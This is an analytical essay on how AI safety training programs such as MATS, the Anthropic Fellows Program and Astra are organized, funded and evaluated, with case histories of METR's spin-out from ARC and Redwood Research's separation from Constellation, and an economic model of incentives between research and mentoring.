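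One of the five was Ryan Kidd, a physicist. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he recalled meeting the MATS organizers in Berkeley and giving them several recommendations, after which they invited him to help run the next round. The organizers then left. One of them, Oliver Zhang, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and another stayed for a single program. Kidd and Christian Smith took over and have led MATS ever since.

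The program survived this change partly because its funding didn't depend on who ran it. Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, had funded it from the start through grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI was the program's fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations for a project that isn't a legal entity. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's grant notices, including *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

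| Date | Who received the money | Partner named in the notice | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | SERI | $195,000 |
| 2022 | BERI | SERI | $1,008,127 |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | SERI | $245,000 |
| November 2023 | BERI | AI Safety Support | $2,641,368 |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | None | $3,382,029 |

By late 2023 Open Philanthropy was naming AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, as the partner instead of SERI. MATS's *Financial Transparency* dates the end of BERI's sponsorship to 2024, when MATS became an independent charity. By then MATS had had its own leaders for roughly two years. BERI gave the new charity $1.5 million in the first half of 2024, probably money it had been holding for the program.

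Kidd thinks MATS is one of the few field-building projects from the summer of 2022 that survived. He credits its willingness to have ordinary things like a human resources department, and his early effort to understand how its main funder made decisions. Founders of projects that closed might explain the difference in other ways.

MATS outgrew its hosts, but most of them were not research groups. BERI handled money, and SERI was a small university initiative. Conjecture did research but hosted only the London program. MATS never had to compete with a research program for one director's time, so its success doesn't show that a research group would be a good first host for a fellowship.

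### Who selects, mentors and pays

At first Kidd chose mentors whose writing had influenced him or who happened to work in the same Berkeley office. When MATS reached 30 participants and had funding for 60, he decided this was an arbitrary way to influence the direction of a field. MATS now asks about 30 outside experts to review mentor applications. For one summer program, 275 people applied to be mentors and MATS rejected roughly 80 percent. It automatically accepted the experts' favorites. For applicants in the middle, staff considered past fellows' ratings of returning mentors and chose new mentors partly to cover a range of research agendas.

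Fellows go through a different process, which drew about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 program, according to an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest on written criteria. On the track for experimental work, the score was 50 percent research skill, 35 percent technical skill and 15 percent soft skills. About 600 applicants reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers.

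MATS's central process now eliminates nearly three-quarters of applicants before any mentor looks at them. Before 2026, mentors' own teams reviewed applications from the beginning. In a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit by Laura Thomas-Walters, Kidd says that mentors, not MATS staff, decide who gets in, but this is now true only of the final choice. Central screening saves mentors a lot of reading, but it also gives MATS more influence over what counts as promise.

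Research managers help with almost everything except the research, and most could not do the mentor's job. *About my job* is by a research manager who had spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services. Others came from academic research, data science or consulting. They need to understand a paper well enough to notice that a project has stalled. Kidd calls people like this "amplifiers" and says safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff need them more than any other kind of employee. If so, MATS competes for its managers with the research groups that lend it mentors.

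MATS also judges the fellows' work. Midway through the program, each fellow submits a research plan that explains which danger the project addresses and how the results would help. Apart from the mentor's opinion, this plan matters most in deciding who can stay for an extension. Employers often ask MATS whom to hire, and staff draw on the plans when they answer.

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing for each fellow for 12 weeks, along with housing, meals and travel. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That figure excludes the most valuable input, the mentors' time, because mentors volunteer. When they mentor during working hours, their employers bear the cost.

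Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to it, gave about 96 percent of the roughly $20.9 million in donations that MATS lists for 2025. AI companies have given computing credits and software instead of cash, such as $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's products in March 2026.

### What happens to MATS alumni

Kidd reports that 80 percent of the people who finished MATS before 2025 work on AI safety, and that about 10 percent have founded an organization or team. He doesn't explain how MATS arrived at these figures.

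A survey from the third quarter of 2025 provides more detail but not much more certainty. It had 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate, but it had 446 alumni at around that time, so about 28 percent answered if everyone received the survey. People with good news are more likely to answer, a caveat included in the analysis. The results are also inconsistent. In the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, between 83 and 100 percent of each cohort work at AI safety organizations, while the summary underneath says 50 to 80 percent or more. For the most recent cohort, the reported figures are 94 percent at a safety organization and 100 percent at a leading AI company. Someone on a company's safety team could count as both, but these numbers are too unreliable to give a precise placement rate.

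The answers about how MATS helped are more useful. Thirty-two people said it improved their research or technical skill, and 30 said it strengthened their résumé. Professional connections were mentioned by 24, a reference from their mentor by 21, and individual support from MATS staff by 13. Résumés and references help employers recognize ability that a person may already have had, so a good part of what MATS provides could be certification.

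None of this includes a control group. Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. She considered MATS among the most transparent. It did publish a response rate, 46 percent, for an earlier survey in which 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. She objected to combining two quite different answers. She was also struck that 30 percent of alumni would have come without a stipend, since people that determined might well have entered the field anyway. Not all alumni work on safety, and *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three who were working on making AI more capable.

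Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster. It chooses the strongest applicants, even if weaker ones would learn more. That may be a sensible policy, but it means alumni would do well even if the program taught them nothing. Thomas-Walters suggested following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would need no change to the program. One reader pointed out that this would reveal little about the few outstanding fellows who may account for most of the benefit. Thomas-Walters answered that those fellows are the most likely to have succeeded without help. MATS is preparing a new impact analysis.

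*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports what fellows said they might have done instead of MATS. They could give several answers, and 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 21 percent mentioned working at a technology company on something else, and only 13 percent mentioned independent research with a mentor. So for many of them, the mentor was probably the main thing MATS added.

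Even a good control group would show only whether MATS works. To learn whether a fellowship works better outside a research group, someone would have to compare MATS trainees with trainees whom the same researchers supervised in their own organization's program. Anthropic would be a good place to try this because its staff mentor in both kinds of program.

### Fellowships for AI companies

The Anthropic Fellows Program looks like a shared program because two organizations, Anthropic and Constellation, run it. Anthropic's researchers propose projects that fit the company's priorities, and fellows choose among them. Each fellow gets about $15,000 of computing a month, and over 65 percent of fellows have published their work. Constellation handles the applications and interviews, according to an Anthropic job advertisement. It also has its own research management staff for the programs it supports.

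By the definition used so far, Anthropic is still a combined organization, because it controls the topics, the mentors and most of what makes the program attractive. Constellation is closer to a contractor. The program couldn't exist without Anthropic's researchers, but if Constellation withdrew, Anthropic could find another recruiting partner or do the work itself. Anthropic has already advertised for its own program lead, and said in the advertisement that its fellows and similar programs had recently led to most of its alignment science team's papers and new hires.

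Constellation's own Astra Fellowship takes place in the same research center, but it is a separate training program, as MATS is. It lasts five months and combines Constellation's research management with outside mentors. More than 80 percent of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at places including Redwood, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as Anthropic.

Who chooses the research topics and who employs the mentors are more informative points of comparison between the Anthropic and Astra fellowships than who reads the applications, which would put both in the same category. Anthropic's fellows get a narrower view of the field than Astra's, but they know when they apply whose priorities they will work on.

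People also move between the programs. Former MATS employees restarted Astra and manage Anthropic's outside safety partnerships, according to Kidd. Henry Sleight was an Astra fellow, then built up MATS's London program and later joined Constellation. Much of what these organizations know about running a fellowship has probably spread this way, without any formal agreement.

### ARC's evaluation team becomes METR

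Research teams can leave a parent organization too. In 2022 Beth Barnes left OpenAI and started a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test whether AI models were becoming dangerous. The team, known as ARC Evals, gave models tasks such as installing a language model on a server, to find out whether an AI could copy itself and pay for its own computers. It worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Christiano advised the team, but it was "largely siloed" from ARC's other work.

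The team had outside support before it left. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* describes a $220,000 grant that Longview Philanthropy recommended, and gives a July 2023 estimate that the team could use millions more over the following 18 months. In September the team announced that it would become independent. In December it took the name METR and described its time at ARC as an incubation period. It has since become one of the field's best-funded research groups, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

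An organization that tests companies' products has a particular reason to be independent. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses free access to their models. If METR had stayed part of ARC, this rule would have had to cover ARC's other research too, or the evaluators would have shared a budget with people who could take that money.

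METR's history supports starting inside a host and leaving later. It offers little evidence on whether training and research interfere with each other, because ARC and METR both continued doing research after they split. METR still works with other groups when a project needs it. In 2026, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

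### What these arrangements cost

A dedicated program can take over admissions and housing, but mentors still have to talk to their fellows. Kidd has compared training in AI safety to an apprenticeship, in which much of the knowledge passes from person to person and few people are qualified to teach it. He says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. But MATS turns away at least 100 would-be mentors it considers good enough, and Kidd passes their names to other programs. The shortage seems to be of the most sought-after mentors, and MATS can relieve it only slowly, as its best alumni become mentors.

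MATS can't give its mentors instructions because they are volunteers. Some readers of the audit proposed that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round to measure what the program adds. Kidd objected that the best mentors want only the best fellows, that MATS can't make them accept anyone else, and that trying would upset the people it most needs to keep. A research group with its own fellowship could make mentoring part of the job and run the experiment, but none has done so.

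Two organizations also have to agree on what they are looking for in applicants. Another reader, who had hired technical staff in industry, described a recruitment round that failed because the interviewers used the same words for different qualities. The reader expected this problem to be worse in programs whose volunteer mentors have different research interests and change from round to round. Central scoring helps only if the people who write the criteria know what each mentor means by a good researcher.

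An independent program has to handle its own paperwork. MATS has bylaws, a whistleblower policy, a conflict of interest policy and a separate British company, all of which it would share with a parent body if it had one. MATS is large enough to handle this, but for a program as small as ARENA, it would be a much larger share of the work.

The greatest risk to a shared program is that the research groups lose interest in it. Anthropic's researchers mentor at MATS and also in Anthropic's own program, where they have a better chance of hiring the people they train. If several companies decided that their staff should mentor only in-house, MATS would lose some of its most sought-after mentors, and it has no researchers of its own to replace them.

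### When a program is ready to leave

The histories of MATS and METR suggest some conditions for a successful spin-out:

- The program has a leader who works on it full time and plans to stay. MATS's original organizers left early, and it might have closed if they had already cut it loose from its hosts.
- Donors support the program by name and would go on doing so without the host. Both MATS and ARC Evals had reached this point before they separated.
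- Someone can handle payroll, contracts and complaints. A fiscal sponsor can do part of this for years, as BERI did for MATS.
- Its mentors or clients come from several organizations, so that it could survive a quarrel with any one of them, including the former host.
- The host and the program have agreed on what happens to the staff, the name and any unspent money, and on whether the host's researchers will continue to help.

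These conditions are inferences from two organizations that did well. Others may have met every condition and failed, and a program that doesn't meet one can sometimes get help. For instance, Constellation runs an incubator that offers new organizations money, operational support and introductions, so they have less need for a research group to host them at first.

The Anthropic Fellows Program could probably find its own leader and donors, but all its mentors work for Anthropic. The company would also have little reason to spin the program out while it supplies so many of Anthropic's new safety researchers.

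## Management attention and the case of Redwood Research

A program that leaves its host needs a full-time leader, and supporters of separation see this as a reason to leave. They argue that leaders' time is scarcer than money or applicants, since a donor can double an organization's budget in a month but a director has only so many working hours.

Suppose a director works 50 hours a week, and each function, such as research or a fellowship, takes 15 of those hours just to keep going, because the director has to approve spending, replace staff who leave, report to donors and deal with complaints. Only the remaining hours go to improving the work, for instance by helping a researcher drop a bad project early. With research alone, the director has 35 such hours. Adding a fellowship leaves 20, or 10 for each function if the director divides them equally. Research therefore loses 25 hours of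 improvement time a week, although the fellowship needs only 15 hours to keep going.

Suppose a second director runs the fellowship as a separate organization. Each director starts with 35 hours a week. If they spend three hours coordinating with each other, each has 32 left. The organizations also need two boards, two payrolls and two sets of accounts, which take money and staff time.

This comparison is unfair to the combined organization because only the separate organizations got a second leader. A combined organization could hire a head of training, who would take over the fellowship's 15 hours of routine work. The director would have to supervise this person. If supervision takes each of them five hours a week, both have 30 hours left.

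| Arrangement | Leaders | Hours left to improve research | Hours left to improve training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 1 | 35 | None |
| Both functions under one director | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two separate organizations | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| One organization with a head of training | 2 | 30 | 30 |

The last two rows are so close that slightly different guesses would reverse their order. Most of the gain comes from having a second capable leader, which splitting an organization doesn't provide.

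The case for separation therefore depends on how much of the job an executive director can delegate. The director of GovAI's training team can presumably run admissions without asking the executive director. But the executive director would still have to step in if the fellowship and the research team both needed the same person, or if a complaint about the fellowship threatened GovAI's reputation. Such problems might take up none of the executive director's time in most weeks, but could take up nearly all of it in a bad month.

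The example leaves out two other factors. A new or fast-growing program takes far more of a director's time than one that has run the same way for years. Free time is also less useful when it is fragmented, especially for a director who does research. Twenty free hours split into half-hour pieces are not much use for deciding whether a research agenda is mistaken.

### Redwood's early growth

Redwood Research, which later gave up its shared office and its bootcamps, began its first research project in mid-2021 with about six staff. Nate Thomas was chief executive, and Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood, was chief technology officer. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who has worked at Redwood since around December 2021, describe what happened next in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

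The founders planned to double the technical staff every six months, a plan Shlegeris now calls foolish. The staff doubled once by January 2022 and nearly doubled again by the middle of that year, when Redwood had about 20 people, many of them interns. Money was easy to get at the time, and talented people were becoming interested in AI safety faster than anyone was hiring them.

In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided that their first project had gone well, a judgment Shlegeris now thinks was premature. The project used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training it on them. The leaders kept some staff on this work and started a second research program, on interpretability. At about the same time, they ran their first bootcamp.

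The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, brought around 40 people to Berkeley in December 2021 for three weeks of intensive programming. Shlegeris wanted to recreate a coding bootcamp he had attended at 19. He remembered learning much faster when someone nearby could help as soon as he got stuck. He hoped that some participants would join Redwood, but he cared just as much about those who would do good research elsewhere or other useful work. He says about 70 percent of the motivation was to help people already interested in AI safety get jobs and do them better. Redwood ran MLAB again over a summer.

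Redwood was also running Constellation, a shared office, at this time. Its 2022 tax filing, as quoted by Intellispect, a site that summarizes such filings, included the office in its mission statement. Redwood spent $12.8 million that year. Its leaders were responsible for two research programs, bootcamps, an office full of other organizations' employees, and a research staff they were trying to double every six months.

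In March 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood counted just over $21 million in funding to date, about a third of it for Constellation. Open Philanthropy provided most of the money, starting with four grants totaling $9.42 million. In August 2022, it added $10.7 million meant to last 18 months. According to the critics, Redwood had between 6 and 15 full-time research staff over two years.

### REMIX and the doubts about interpretability

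In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for REMIX, its interpretability program. The critics had heard that many of the projects had too little mentoring and failed in predictable ways. This is plausible, because even if every researcher at Redwood had mentored, each would have had at least two trainees and possibly eight. The critics also estimated that up to 30 percent of Redwood's spending went to scaling up projects such as REMIX before it had a research agenda it was confident in.

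Shlegeris recalls coming to doubt the agenda he was teaching while REMIX was under way. During a week in December 2022 when the participants were on vacation, he walked around the classroom alone, wondering whether this kind of interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and became increasingly skeptical. Greenblatt, however, says they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

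Shlegeris's story fits the attention argument well, since he thought hard about Redwood's most important decision when the trainees were away. But preparing the talks may have made him notice the problem. And if Greenblatt is right, the leaders had their doubts in time to cancel or shrink the program and went ahead anyway, so more free time might not have changed their decision.

It's also unclear how much a separate organization would have helped. The participants needed mentors who understood Redwood's methods. The obvious candidates were Redwood's own researchers, who would have spent the same hours mentoring even if another organization had run the program. But an independent director might have refused to admit 30 people without a promise of enough mentors. Inside Redwood, the people who wanted a large program also decided how much mentoring was enough.

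### What Redwood's critics and leaders blamed

The critics found Redwood's research output underwhelming for the money and staff time it had used. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that the critics' way of judging research would make any ambitious program look bad in its early years. But Thomas agreed that the rate of output was too low.

The critics blamed poor management, premature growth and a shortage of experienced machine learning researchers. About ten people had left, some after layoffs, and the critics had heard of burnout and of firings with little warning. They also passed on complaints about the atmosphere at Constellation and said the leaders gave these complaints too little attention. They did not argue that the office and bootcamps had taken the leaders' time away from research, though a commenter who had attended MLAB came closer, praising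 the teaching but calling such outreach "plausibly a distraction from the core mission."

Thomas thought Redwood's most important mistake was trying to grow too quickly, which had put stress on inexperienced managers. He did not blame the mix of functions either. He traced the mistake partly to the lack of a clear idea of what kind of research Redwood was supposed to produce. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him several times about growing too fast. He had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow Redwood's learning and shut people out of the field, but he now thought he had been wrong. He expected each person to get better management with a smaller staff.

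Thomas may have been reluctant to blame Constellation, which he went on to lead. Still, his explanation is plausible, and it is also partly about leaders' attention. New researchers need someone to choose their projects, read their work and tell them when it isn't good enough. In the example above, rapid growth would mean the director had to spend more than 15 hours on research before being able to improve anything. Thomas's account therefore supports the premise that leaders' time was short, but suggests that hiring researchers used up much of it. A group that only did research would have had the same trouble if it had tried to double every six months.

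Shlegeris and Greenblatt also emphasize other causes. Shlegeris regrets hiring so many people before Redwood knew what it wanted to be good at, and starting with a long project when a one-month project would have taught the team more. Greenblatt thinks many of the mistakes in their interpretability work happened because they weren't very good researchers yet. An experienced research leader might have helped more than closing the bootcamps. Redwood talked seriously with two, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris believes either would have made a larger staff work much better. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less about running research then than he does now.

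The training also did a lot of good, some of it for Redwood. Greenblatt first came to write teaching material for MLAB and help teach it, and Redwood then moved him into research. He later did much of the early work on AI control. He might have ended up doing that work without MLAB, but a bootcamp that brings in even one such person can be worth many hours of a director's time. The example above counts only the director's time spent on a program, not the leaders it may bring in.

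Other organizations also benefited. Beth Barnes, who attended MLAB and was then leading ARC Evals, said that Redwood's training and recruiting had been her team's largest single source of hires, supplying three employees and two people on trial. She added that using Constellation's office had saved her team from finding its own while it was getting started. Barnes acknowledged that she was close friends with people at Redwood and agreed that its management had been poor in some ways. Her advice included management coaching for Shlegeris if he kept managing people.

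Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of MLAB's participants now work on AI safety, but that many of them would have done so without it. If he is right about the numbers, the bootcamp may have been good for the field even if it slowed Redwood's research. A director who considered only the research group's output would probably have closed it sooner than was best for the field.

### How Constellation separated from Redwood

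Constellation became a separate organization in the second half of 2023, and the transfer of assets continued into 2024. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* announced $3 million for the office, which people from roughly 20 organizations were using. The notice still described Constellation as a project of Redwood. Longterm Wiki's *Grant zlYR-k8r4n* lists a $5.3 million general support grant to Redwood in the same month. The office and the research group thus each had their own funding before they had fully separated.

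Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* dates the new legal entity to 2023. It also lists the main transfer, in which Redwood handed over a $4.34 million grant that it could spend only on Constellation, along with other assets. By the end of the year, Constellation had 13 employees.

Thomas's pay suggests that he moved to Constellation around September 2023. Constellation paid him about $91,000 in 2023 and $275,000 in 2024, according to *Constellation Research Center Inc*, LucidoData's summary of tax filings. If his salary was the same in both years, the 2023 figure covers about four months. The new entity received its tax-exempt status in January 2024, according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*. Later that year, Redwood passed on to it another $250,000 grant and about $430,000 worth of improvements to leased property, according to Siviq, another site that publishes tax filings.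 When Open Philanthropy next gave Constellation general support, it described Constellation as an independent research center.

In 2025 Redwood Research still listed Thomas as chair of its board while he was running Constellation, so the split had not freed him from all responsibility for research. He no longer runs Constellation, and The Org's *Nate Thomas* now describes him as a founder and adviser. Nicole Ross, who led Constellation's events team, is interim chief executive. Constellation's board is responsible for finding a permanent successor, a task that would have fallen to Redwood's leaders before the split.

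Independence also meant more administration. In 2024, Constellation advertised for a *Chief Operating Officer* to manage a team of ten and help direct its strategy. It now has its own heads of human resources and finance, a director of operations, and another director responsible for finance, legal work and compliance. A large research center would need some of these people even if Redwood still owned it, but other tasks exist only because there are two organizations. For instance, Constellation must maintain its own charity registration in California, which Cause IQ showed as delinquent in February 2025, a status that often means paperwork is late.

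Constellation soon became much larger than Redwood. It took in about $12.6 million in 2024, while Redwood spent $2.9 million, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. If the two had stayed together and grown in the same way, most of the staff and money under Redwood's director would have had nothing to do with Redwood's research. The argument about management attention was therefore stronger in 2024 than in 2022, when Constellation accounted for about a third of Redwood's funding.

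### Redwood after the split

Redwood's research went much better after this, though with far fewer people. It had four full-time staff when it wrote its first paper on AI control in late 2023. The project took about four months, with two or three people working on it at a time. Redwood then shrank to just Shlegeris and Greenblatt, before growing again to 12 full-time employees by the time they recorded the podcast.

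The timing makes it hard to give the split much credit for the control work. That work grew out of a meeting at which Ajeya Cotra asked what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Greenblatt spent months on the question, and the team took another month or so to find a suitable experiment. Given those months and the date of the paper, this thinking probably began before Thomas joined Constellation's payroll.

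Too much else also changed in 2023 to credit the split with the improvement. Redwood gave up the interpretability agenda and the adversarial training project, and most of the people who worked on them left. Thomas and Shlegeris had made most of the hiring decisions, but Greenblatt, who was more wary of a large staff, gained more influence over hiring. The leaders had also learned from two years of mistakes. For a while they planned to close Redwood and join AI companies, which made them less keen to hire and other people less keen to join Redwood. A better topic, a smaller team or more experience could each explain the improvement on its own. Shlegeris also credits luck, because the first control experiment happened to be unusually easy to set up.

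Redwood's next big control project, which studied AI agents that take many actions in a row, took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the first. Shlegeris says this was mainly because people's attention was divided between projects. Some were also inexperienced, MATS fellows and others came and went, and for part of the time only one person worked on the project full time. By then Constellation was independent, so the office can't have been the distraction. A research group can spread its leaders' attention too thinly even if it only does research.

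Redwood still does some training. Some of its staff now manage MATS fellows as part of their jobs. Greenblatt describes the number of fellows and interns as partly an experiment and isn't sure how many Redwood should take in future. This arrangement is easier to adjust than a bootcamp or an office lease, since Redwood can take fewer fellows in the next round if its researchers are too busy.

Redwood also continues to hire people who came through Constellation. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher whom Constellation quotes on its website, says he probably wouldn't have got his job, at least not so soon, without Constellation's Visiting Fellows program.

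## Staff incentives when research is easier to measure than training

A researcher who also mentors a fellow decides every week how to divide their time between research and mentoring. Publishing a paper will probably help the researcher's career more than teaching the fellow to design experiments, because anyone can look up the paper, while the fellow's progress is hard to see and harder to credit to one mentor.

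In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed what happens when an employer wants two things from a worker and can measure only one of them well. Rewards affect which tasks people work on as well as how hard they work. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to their students' test scores might put more effort into teaching basic skills and less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the best contract can be a fixed salary, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

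### A simple version of the model

Take a research group with two employees who can each do both research and training. Each puts effort *r* into research and *t* into training, at a personal cost of (*r* + *t*)²/2, so the more they already do, the more tiring the next hour is. The group rewards research at 1 per unit, in pay, promotion or praise. It can see only part of what training achieves, so training earns 0.8 per unit. Each employee therefore chooses *r* and *t* to maximize

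*r* + 0.8*t* − (*r* + *t*)²/2.

An hour of training is as tiring as an hour of research but earns less, so neither employee does any training. Each does more research until the effort of another unit would outweigh the pay for it, which happens at *r* = 1. Together, the two generalists produce two units of research and no training.

If the group gives one employee only research and the other only training, the researcher still stops at 1 and the trainer stops at 0.8, where the reward for another unit no longer exceeds the effort it takes.

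| Arrangement | Reward for research | Reward for training | Total research | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Two generalists, equal rewards | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two specialists | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the group specializes, it produces one less unit of research and 0.8 more units of training. That is worthwhile if a unit of training is worth at least 1.25 units of research. If the group also counts the effort its staff save, a unit of training only has to be worth about as much as a unit of research. A group that cares only about papers should let both employees do research.

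The middle row shows another solution, which is to reward research less. With a reward of 0.8 for each task, the employees don't mind how they divide their time, so the director can ask for equal amounts, but they also work less. The specialists produce as much training and more research, because the group can reward its researcher fully without tempting its trainer to switch.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a similar result in a more general model, where an employer divides many small tasks between two workers. The employer does best by giving each task to only one worker, with all the easily measured tasks going to one and all the hard-to-measure tasks going to the other. The worker with the easily measured tasks should have stronger incentives and a heavier workload. This holds even when both workers are equally good at research and teaching.

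### From separate jobs to separate organizations

This is a reason to assign research and training to different staff, which a combined organization can do. GovAI has a separate training team, so it could reward its researchers for papers without drawing staff away from its fellowships.

A separate organization might still help with promotions. Researchers who run an organization may judge its training staff by research standards, or overlook them. At a dedicated program, training is the main route to senior positions. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, describes research managers who have gone on to lead their own teams, and offers up to $200,000 a year in Berkeley for a senior post managing one to four others. A combined organization could offer the same, but its leaders would have to make a deliberate effort to do so.

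The director of a combined organization has the same problem as staff who do both research and training. If outsiders judge the organization mostly by its papers, the director has a reason to move money and good managers from training to research, even if different staff do each job.

However, some of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss favors keeping hard-to-measure work in-house. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople where it was difficult to measure what each person sold, and to use independent sales agents elsewhere. Their explanation is that agents who live on commission neglect work that earns them none, such as promoting a new product, while a salaried employee will do it if asked. The comparison with nonprofits is loose, since their staff don't work on commission, but a dedicated training organization is a little like the independent agent because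 it has to keep showing donors results. A training team inside a research group could spend a year improving a course without results to show, provided the director trusted the team.

Much of the most valuable training also can't be separated from research. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up tasks. Even at MATS, which has research managers, a mentor who is also trying to publish usually supervises the research. Moving the fellowship to another organization doesn't resolve the mentor's conflict between mentoring and publishing, and could make it worse. A research group that runs its own fellowship can count mentoring toward promotion, but it has less reason to reward a researcher for training another organization's fellows, who may go to work elsewhere.

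Research groups already seem to depend on each other's training. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Many therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, which makes sense for each group but requires someone else to have trained those people first.

A group can also use rules instead of rewards, such as reserving one day a week for mentoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to restrict competing activities most where performance is hardest to measure. The rule would guarantee that the mentor is present, but not that they give the fellow's project much thought.

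Later work complicates the advice to make one person responsible for each task. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, found that it can be better for several workers to share a task that is hard to measure. In a research group, this might mean that every researcher mentors one fellow, instead of one person mentoring all the fellows.

### How much do measured rewards matter?

Some evidence from other workplaces fits the model. *Multitasking at work* (Bartel, 2017) describes Australian manufacturing workers who helped their colleagues less when promotion depended on individual performance. In *Piece Rates and Multitasking*, the economist Klein (2015) says, half-jokingly, that he has heard that professors at research universities neglect teaching, even if they care about it, because administrators find research easier to count.

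But rewarding one task doesn't always harm the other. Klein's *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (2012) summarizes work by Omar Al-Ubaydli and three other economists, who argue that paying workers for measured output can suggest to them that their employer is good at monitoring in general, so they may take more care even over work the employer can't easily measure.

Research is easier to measure than training only in some respects. Papers are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether they have made AI safer. Training also gives quick feedback, as 80,000 Hours points out, because an organizer can survey participants and change the next program. If research and training are about equally hard to measure, the incentive argument for separating them largely disappears.

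The model's prediction is also sensitive to how much staff enjoy training others. If the two generalists enjoyed it enough to add 0.3 to its reward, a unit of training would be worth 1.1 to them, and they would stop doing research. Real people don't switch so completely, partly because they get tired of doing one thing. But a modest liking for teaching could outweigh the difference in measured rewards.

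Some people clearly like mentoring. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* is by a research manager who enjoys helping people and learning about many research areas but does not enjoy doing research. A bonus for papers would probably not draw this person away from working with fellows. Cameron Holmes, who describes research management at MATS in *About my job*, found working with fellows more rewarding than internal projects, but took on more of those projects because they might do more good. By the end, Holmes was spending less than half the time on direct research management. Both accounts come from people who chose the job, so they provide little evidence about researchers whose employers ask them to mentor.

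Mentoring can also help the mentor's research. A fellow may run experiments that the mentor has no time for, and the mentor may co-author the resulting paper. If that added 0.3 to the value of each unit of training, it would have the same effect as enjoying the work. But if a fellow's work helps only the organization, the mentor's incentives stay the same, so a group that wants more mentoring might start by giving mentors credit for it.

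### Careers in training

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues that researchers often get higher status, better pay, and better access to offices and advisers than people who build organizations. He writes that even successful founders tend to work in research-heavy roles, and that training programs have less prestige than the research groups they helped create. Kidd acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest and less evidence than he would like. One reader replied that founding an organization already brings high status, at least once it seems to be doing well. Even if that is true of founders, it may not be true of their staff.

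Pay is probably not the main problem. MATS advertises $130,000 to $180,000 for an ordinary research manager in Berkeley with two to five years of relevant experience. 80,000 Hours says the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, but that many field-building salaries are comparable to those for similar private-sector work.

Training staff may be at a greater disadvantage when they want to change jobs. Researchers can show a future employer their papers, while the organizer of a fellowship has less to show and may have to explain to people outside the field why it mattered. 80,000 Hours also thinks that field-builders get less guidance from experienced colleagues, and that moving from research or policy into field-building is easier than moving the other way. A graduate who likes both research and field-building therefore has a good reason to try research first.

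Putting research managers' names on papers would help. MATS says some of its managers have been credited as co-authors on conference papers they supported, which suggests the practice isn't routine. But if authorship became the main reward, managers would have a reason to focus on fellows who were close to publishing and neglect those who were struggling.

A combined organization can offer its teachers a way into research, as Redwood did for Ryan Greenblatt. This probably makes teaching jobs more attractive, but the training team can also lose its best people to the research team. A dedicated training program can lose them too. Holmes left MATS for the UK's AI Security Institute, though to continue in research management.

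Several organizations have had trouble filling these jobs. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, January 2026) described research management as a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The article draws heavily on a conversation with Kidd, so it doesn't independently confirm his complaint. According to a later 80,000 Hours career review, IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for students who organize university groups have also gone on to research roles.

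Only rough figures exist for applicants per job. People who run programs for non-researchers report that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs attract five or fewer. Those other jobs can still receive hundreds of applications, but few applicants meet the requirements, which often include knowing the field well. Most AI safety fellowships train researchers, so newcomers who want to do other work have fewer ways to learn about the field. That could cause a shortage of qualified applicants even if training jobs had the status Kidd wants for them.

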